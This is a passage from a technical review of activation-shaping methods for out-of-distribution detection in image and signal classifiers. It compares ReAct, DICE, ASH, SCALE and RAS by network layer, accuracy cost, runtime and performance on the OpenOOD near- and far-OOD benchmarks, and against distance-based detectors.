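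### Editing an earlier layer

An engineer can also apply these edits before the penultimate layer. A ResNet-50 has four main groups of layers, called blocks, and averages the last block's output over the image to get the penultimate activations. The table shows ImageNet results for edits at different points in the network. ASH uses p = 90 throughout, and the accuracy column is for ASH. All figures are percentages.

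| Position | ReAct, FPR95 | ASH version | ASH, FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 84.83 | ASH-P | 93.55 | 28.57 |
| Second block | 76.25 | ASH-P | 70.45 | 62.78 |
| Third block | 63.87 | ASH-P | 63.38 | 75.36 |
| Third block | – | ASH-S | 98.51 | 5.21 |
| Fourth block | – | ASH-S | 34.69 | 75.83 |
| Penultimate layer | 31.43 | ASH-S | 22.80 | 74.98 |
| No edit | 58.41 | – | 58.41 | 76.13 |

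When applied in the first three blocks, both methods have a higher FPR95 than the unedited energy score. Sun and colleagues explain that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which familiar and unfamiliar images share. Activations in those layers are therefore similar for both kinds of image, and clipping does little to separate them. Clipping later also worked better in their CIFAR-100 network, where FPR95 fell from 90.86% when they clipped after the first block to 59.61% after the last.

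Accuracy collapses when ASH-S is applied at the third block because of scaling. With pruning alone, the network still classifies 75.36% of images correctly, but adding the multiplier exp(r) cuts accuracy to 5.21%. Many of the pruned values would have had no effect anyway, because Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH just before a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

At the penultimate layer, the multiplier scales all the logits together and barely affects which one is largest. After the third block, the scaled activations still have to pass through many layers whose normalization constants suit activations of normal size. Suppose a later unit's values have a stored mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A value of 12 normalizes to 1, but if ASH-S has multiplied it by 2.72, it becomes 32.6 and normalizes to 11.3. Values this extreme in many units at once would probably make the final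 features meaningless.

ASH-S works at the fourth block but is about 12 points worse than at the penultimate layer. This may be because the values before the ReLU can be negative, which makes r unreliable, as it is in transformers. Djurisic and colleagues say the penultimate layer is best for both detection and accuracy, but in their results the fourth block preserves accuracy slightly better.

Guglielmo and Masana tried RAS at every layer of three ResNet-18 networks. A layer other than the penultimate one gave clearly better results only on CIFAR-10, where it was a batch normalization layer inside the fourth block. Editing several layers at once sometimes helped on the CIFAR datasets but made results worse on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Finding a better layer requires OOD data, so users avoid tuning RAS only if they accept the penultimate layer by convention.

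### What the edits do to classification

If a system uses the edited logits for both the label and the score, the edit can change some labels. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50 networks, in percent, at each method's main setting.

| Method | Without the edit | With the edit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-B, p = 65 | 76.13 | 74.12 | 2.01 |
| DICE, p = 0.7 | 75.20 | 73.82 | 1.38 |
| ReAct, p = 90 | 75.08 | 73.75 | 1.33 |
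| ASH-S, p = 90 | 76.13 | 74.98 | 1.15 |
| RAS | 76.17 | 76.04 | 0.13 |
| SCALE, p = 85 | 76.18 | 76.18 | 0.00 |

Starting accuracies differ by about a point between papers, so the losses are easier to compare than the final accuracies. In Sun and colleagues' paper, ReAct lowers accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, a loss of 1.33 points, which is 0.18 more than ASH-S loses. Djurisic and colleagues write that ReAct lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75%, a loss of 2.38 points, but they took the 73.75% from Sun and colleagues, whose network had the lower starting accuracy.

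The best percentile for detection isn't always the best for accuracy. ASH-B detects OOD images best around p = 70 but classifies most accurately between p = 80 and p = 90, because at lower percentiles it overwrites more of the activations with a single value. As p decreases, ASH-S becomes much worse at detection by p = 70, but it loses almost no accuracy even at p = 65, where its accuracy is 76.01%.

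A system can avoid this trade-off by running the original final layer a second time, on the unedited activations, to label the inputs it accepts. For a ResNet-50, this adds about 2 million multiplications, or about 0.05% of the roughly 4 billion in the whole network. Sun and Li call the overhead minimal, but it is this small only for edits near the end of the network. After an edit at the third block, the system would also have to run the fourth block again.

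### Memory and running time

The methods also differ in what they must compute in advance. ASH and SCALE store only p and the detector's threshold. ReAct adds one number, the ceiling. RAS stores an average profile with one value per unit, or 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana also tried a separate profile for each ImageNet class, which requires about 2 million numbers, and found no improvement.

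DICE takes the most computation to prepare. To measure the average contributions, Sun and Li ran the entire ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million images, through the network, which they need to do only once. Each average contribution is a weight times a mean activation, so the calculation only has to keep 2,048 running means. A smaller sample of images would probably estimate them well. The mask needs one bit for each of the 2,048,000 weights, or about 256 kilobytes.

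Guglielmo and Masana timed the methods on 10,000 inputs with an ImageNet ResNet-18:

| Method | Milliseconds per batch | Relative to energy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 18.39 | 1.00 |
| ReAct | 18.63 | 1.01 |
| ASH-S | 19.07 | 1.04 |
| SCALE | 19.33 | 1.05 |
| RAS | 19.52 | 1.06 |
| DICE | 27.79 | 1.51 |
| ODIN | 89.33 | 4.86 |

Clipping needs one comparison per unit. ASH and SCALE also have to find a percentile, which doesn't require a full sort. RAS sorts the activations, but sorting 2,048 numbers takes only about 22,500 comparisons, far less computation than the final layer. All four methods should take an even smaller share of the total computation on a larger network.

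The 51% slowdown for DICE is probably avoidable. A system can multiply the weights by the mask once and store the result, and the masked layer then takes no longer to run than the original. Given the measured time, the test code seems to have repeated some of this work for every batch.

ODIN is slow because shifting the input requires a backward pass through the whole network, to find the effect of each pixel, and then another forward pass. AdaSCALE also needs a backward pass for every input to choose which pixels to alter, so its running time should be closer to ODIN's than to SCALE's.

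## Do the gains hold on harder tests?

ReAct, DICE and ASH each use their own choice of networks and settings, and most of their OOD images look quite unlike the training images. The OpenOOD benchmark allows fairer comparisons through shared networks and test sets, and its version 1.5 separates near-OOD sets from far-OOD ones.

For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. The classes in SSB-hard come from a larger version of ImageNet and were chosen for their similarity in meaning to the 1,000 training classes. NINCO contains images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand to confirm they show no ImageNet class. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O (a broad collection of photographs).

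### Smaller gains on near-OOD images

Xu and colleagues tested SCALE on these sets with the ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | Near average | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.08 | 79.70 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 73.02 | 81.73 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH-S | 74.72 | 84.54 | 79.63 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 77.35 | 85.37 | 81.36 | 96.53 |

SCALE beat the energy score by 5.47 AUROC points on the near sets and 7.06 on the far sets, but it removed a much larger share of the errors on the far sets. An error here is an ID–OOD pair that the detector ranks wrongly, and the percentage of such pairs is 100% minus AUROC. SCALE cut this percentage from 10.53% to 3.47% on the far sets, removing two-thirds of the errors, and from 24.11% to 18.64% on the near sets, removing less than a quarter. ReAct removed 40% of the errors on the far sets and only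 6% on the near sets.

SCALE beats ASH-S by 1.73 points on the near sets but by only 0.06 points on the far sets, although the text of the SCALE paper gives the far-set margin as 0.26.

On near-OOD images, clipping performs about as well as a simpler method. MSP with temperature scaling reached 77.14% on the near sets, almost the same as ReAct. On the far sets it reached 87.56%, much worse than ReAct.

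Methods that rely on an abnormal spread of activations probably help less with detecting near-OOD images because those images' activations are less unusual. In Xu and colleagues' bell-curve test, the average p-value for SSB-hard was 0.262, close to ImageNet's 0.296 and well above iNaturalist's 0.083.

The network's training affected near-OOD detection more than the choice between ASH-S and SCALE did. Xu and colleagues applied SCALE to a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training image. This network's AUROC on the near sets was 83.55%, 2.19 points higher than the standard network's. On the far sets it was 95.99%, slightly lower than the standard network's.

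### Two definitions of FPR95

AUROC is the safer metric for comparing OpenOOD results with the original ones, because OpenOOD computes FPR95 differently. Its code treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector rejects when its threshold rejects 95% of OOD inputs. Sun and colleagues measured the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

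The two definitions can give very different numbers. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the ResNet-50's energy scores average 17.16 on ImageNet images (standard deviation 4.38) and 11.39 on iNaturalist images (standard deviation 1.77). If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images would also accept about 79% of iNaturalist images, while one that rejects 95% of iNaturalist images would also reject about 26% of ImageNet images. The paper's FPR95 is 31.30%, which fits OpenOOD's definition.

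Sun and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 55.72% for the energy score on iNaturalist, yet the two AUROC figures are almost the same (89.95% and 90.63%). AUROC doesn't depend on which class counts as positive.

### A different order on CIFAR-10

Guglielmo and Masana compared the methods on OpenOOD's ResNets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs. The far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures and Places365. The table gives AUROC in percent, with near and far averages calculated from the published results for each set.

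| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, all | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 84.03 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 90.00 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | 87.15 | 87.1 | 90.4 | 89.31 |
| DICE | 73.1 | 90.9 | 83.80 | 78.3 | 84.2 | 82.27 |
| ASH-B | 78.2 | 95.8 | 88.75 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 77.50 |
| ASH-S | 79.5 | 96.5 | 89.68 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 82.90 |
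| SCALE | 81.3 | 96.5 | 90.42 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 85.18 |
| RAS | 76.8 | 93.1 | 86.55 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 90.24 |

The overall averages weight every OOD set equally, so the far sets make up three-fifths of the ImageNet average and two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 average. Weighting the near and far groups equally wouldn't change the order of the methods in either average. The weighting matters more for DICE, whose ImageNet average combines a gain of 1.5 points on the far sets with a loss of 2.8 on the near ones.

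The ImageNet figures for SCALE are within about 0.1 points of those of Xu and colleagues. But both papers used the same downloaded network, so the agreement confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the gain carries over to other ResNet-50s.

On CIFAR-10, only RAS beat the energy score, and its lead of 0.24 points is too small to mean much. Guglielmo and Masana tested three separately trained networks, and the energy score's AUROC on a given OOD set had a standard deviation of about one point across them. SCALE scored 4.82 points below the energy score, a much larger difference. This gap was about as large on the far-OOD sets as on the near-OOD ones, so the difficulty of near-OOD images doesn't explain it.

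### Test sets, tuning or the network?

These losses contrast with the results first reported for CIFAR-10. With a DenseNet-101, average AUROC rose from the energy score's 94.57% to 95.24% with DICE, 96.61% with ASH-S and 97.27% with SCALE. Those experiments used a different network and a different group of OOD sets, but house numbers, Textures and Places365 appear in both groups. Averaging AUROC over these three sets gives:

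| Method | DenseNet-101 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.69 | 90.17 |
| ReAct | 92.46 | 89.62 |
| DICE | 91.07 | 82.18 |
| SCALE | 95.14 | 85.08 |

On the same OOD sets, SCALE gained 4.5 points with the DenseNet and lost 5.1 with the ResNet, so the choice of sets can't explain the reversal. The two experiments may have used different images from each set or resized them differently. But the energy score did about equally well in both, which suggests the images were similarly hard. The two classifiers are also about equally accurate, at 94.53% and 95.06%.

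Poor tuning is an unlikely cause because Guglielmo and Masana used each method's best configuration. But they must have searched a limited range. At a very low percentile, r is close to 1 for every input, so SCALE ranks inputs almost as the energy score does. A search that included such percentiles could have avoided most of the loss, but SCALE would then have had little effect.

The remaining explanation is the network itself, including how it was trained. This fits Guglielmo and Masana's finding that OOD images have weaker top activations than ID images in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. We would need the same measurement for the DenseNet to confirm that its OOD images have stronger top activations than its ID images.

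ReAct's results on CIFAR-10 look less contradictory when we compare networks of the same type. Clipping raised AUROC by 0.70 points with Sun and colleagues' ResNet-18 and lowered it by 0.69 points with OpenOOD's. Both changes are smaller than the variation between training runs, so clipping probably has little effect on CIFAR-10.

The gains on CIFAR-100 also shrank. SCALE raised AUROC from 81.19% to 90.74% with a DenseNet-101, but only from 80.15% to 81.29% with a ResNet-18. With the ResNet, ASH-S gained about 2.1 points on the far sets and nothing on the near ones.

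### Familiar classes under unfamiliar conditions

The standard tests use clean ID images, but a deployed classifier may receive blurred or badly lit photographs of familiar classes. Full-spectrum OOD detection adds such images to the ID test set, so the detector should accept them while rejecting images of new classes. Guglielmo and Masana ran this test with the ImageNet ResNet-50.

The energy score's average AUROC fell from 84.03% in the standard test to 66.67% in the harder one, and ASH-S's fell from 89.68% to 76.25%, so ASH-S's lead grew from 5.65 to 9.58 points. About five-sixths of this lead came from the far sets. On SSB-hard, ASH-S reached only 54.66%, barely better than guessing. Similarly, when Dietterich and Guyer blurred familiar objects, their detector could barely distinguish them from novel ones.

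Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, studied a different case, where the same conditions affect both ID and OOD images, as when fog covers everything a camera sees. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity, including noise, blur, snow and compression. Their ImageNet classifier was a RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network that ends in a ReLU, and they used the ASH-P version of ASH. The table gives average AUROC over five OOD sets, in percent.

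| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 85.52 | 76.15 |
| ReAct | 70.67 | 64.04 |
| ASH-P | 85.77 | 76.44 |
| SCALE | 87.02 | 78.06 |

SCALE's small gains held on corrupted images. It gained 1.50 points on clean images and 1.91 on corrupted ones. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it gained 0.74 points on clean images and 2.52 on corrupted ones.

ReAct did much worse than the energy score. Clipping made detection 14.85 points worse on clean images and slightly less, 12.11 points, worse on corrupted ones. Lee and colleagues argue that methods relying on training data suffer under such shifts because that data no longer matches the test images, but this doesn't explain ReAct's result, since the loss was already there on clean images. The ceiling seems to have suited this network badly even without corruption. This is another rectified network that didn't benefit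 from clipping.

### Identifying radio transmitters

The methods need only activations and a final linear layer, so they also apply to data other than images. For example, a classifier can learn to recognise known radio transmitters by the slight differences that small manufacturing flaws cause in their signals, and a signal from an unfamiliar transmitter is then an OOD input.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi trained a one-dimensional ResNet-18 on short signal segments from three base stations, recorded on two days. They treated each combination of station and day as a class, giving six ID classes, and used a fourth station as the OOD source. They tested ReAct, VRA and the seven-parameter curve PLF, each with the energy score.

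They tuned the methods in two ways. In the first, they tuned on the fourth station's signals from one day and tested on its signals from the other day. The second, called simulated hold-out tuning, needed no OOD data. They trained six extra networks, each on four of the six known classes, and chose the settings that best separated the two omitted classes from the other four. They then ran the detector on the original network with these settings. The table gives AUROC in percent.

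| Method | Tuning data | Test on day 1 | Test on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Fourth station, other day | 87.6 | 53.4 |
| ReAct | Held-out known classes | 93.1 | 49.7 |
| VRA | Fourth station, other day | 86.6 | 70.6 |
| VRA | Held-out known classes | 95.0 | 69.6 |
| PLF | Fourth station, other day | 45.0 | 75.7 |
| PLF | Held-out known classes | 93.2 | 75.8 |

With hold-out tuning, ReAct worked well on the first day's signals but was no better than guessing on the second day's. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the second day's signals may overlap more with the known stations' signals in the network's representation. This failure is hard to see in their combined AUROC for ReAct, 85.8%, because five-sixths of the recordings come from the first day.

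PLF's 45.0% is probably an example of the overfitting that Mondal and Sundaramoorthi warn about. ReAct reached 87.6% after tuning on the same signals.

The experiment provides little evidence of how much activation shaping itself helps. Its baseline was an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input and flags the input as unfamiliar if the reconstruction error is large. The autoencoder reached 46.7%, but isolating the effect of shaping would require a comparison with the energy score on unedited activations. The test also included only one unfamiliar transmitter, the fourth station.

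### Comparison with distance-based and hybrid detectors

A method can improve on the energy score and still be worse than a different kind of detector. The table compares shaping methods with a nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) and ViM, which combines the energy score with distance. RMDS measures how far an input lies from the nearest class, then subtracts the input's distance from the training data as a whole. The ResNet figures come from Guglielmo and Masana, and the RegNetY figures come from Lee and colleagues, who used partly different OOD sets. All figures are AUROC in percent.

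| Detector | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RegNetY, clean ImageNet | RegNetY, corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03 | 90.00 | 85.52 | 76.15 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 89.31 | 70.67 | 64.04 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 85.18 | 87.02 | 78.06 |
| KNN | 82.55 | 92.19 | 75.87 | 37.77 |
| RMDS | 82.63 | 91.40 | 91.03 | 50.69 |
| ViM | 84.44 | 91.88 | 87.60 | 30.28 |

SCALE leads on the ImageNet ResNet-50, but all three distance-based detectors beat it on CIFAR-10. RMDS also beats it on the clean RegNetY test, so shaping's success on one ImageNet network doesn't extend to every other rectified network. In other evidence from 2026, AdaSCALE reached 91.62% on the ResNet-50, slightly above SCALE, but the hybrid detector CORE tied with SCALE on a ResNet-50 in a separate comparison.

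KNN's results on the ResNet-50 depend heavily on the OOD set. It reached 97.09% on Textures but only 62.57% on SSB-hard, almost ten points below the energy score's result. SSB-hard requires fine distinctions between similar classes, and an image can lie close to the training data without belonging to any of its classes.

The detectors that use distance did far worse than SCALE on corrupted images. They compare each new image with stored information about clean training images, so a snowy photograph of a familiar object may seem far from the training data. ViM did worst, usually rating corrupted OOD images as more familiar than corrupted images of familiar objects.

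Lee and colleagues' own detector, DART, avoids fixed reference data by learning from the inputs it receives:

1. Split the first batch into probable ID and OOD inputs using MSP, and average the activations of each group. The two averages are the ID and OOD prototypes.
2. For each input in the next batch, measure its distances d_ID and d_OOD to the two prototypes, and compute 1 − d_ID/(d_ID + d_OOD).
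3. Split the batch by this score, leave out extreme inputs, and move each prototype towards the average of its group.

DART repeats the last two steps for each later batch and averages the scores from several layers. It reached 96.13% on clean images and 89.05% on corrupted ones, ahead of every method in the table. But it solves an easier problem, because it can learn what the current OOD inputs look like. In the main tests, half of each batch was OOD, and all the OOD images came from one set.

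Suppose the prototypes are two of the constructed inputs, the original ID input, (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5), and the OOD input with a spike, (0, 0, 1.5, 4.5). The unusually clear picture of class A, (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0), then scores 0.67, while the OOD input with even activations, (1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3), scores higher, at 0.81, because it is unlike the OOD prototype. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness with a ResNet-50: DART's AUROC fell to 68.08% when they mixed all five OOD sets in one stream.
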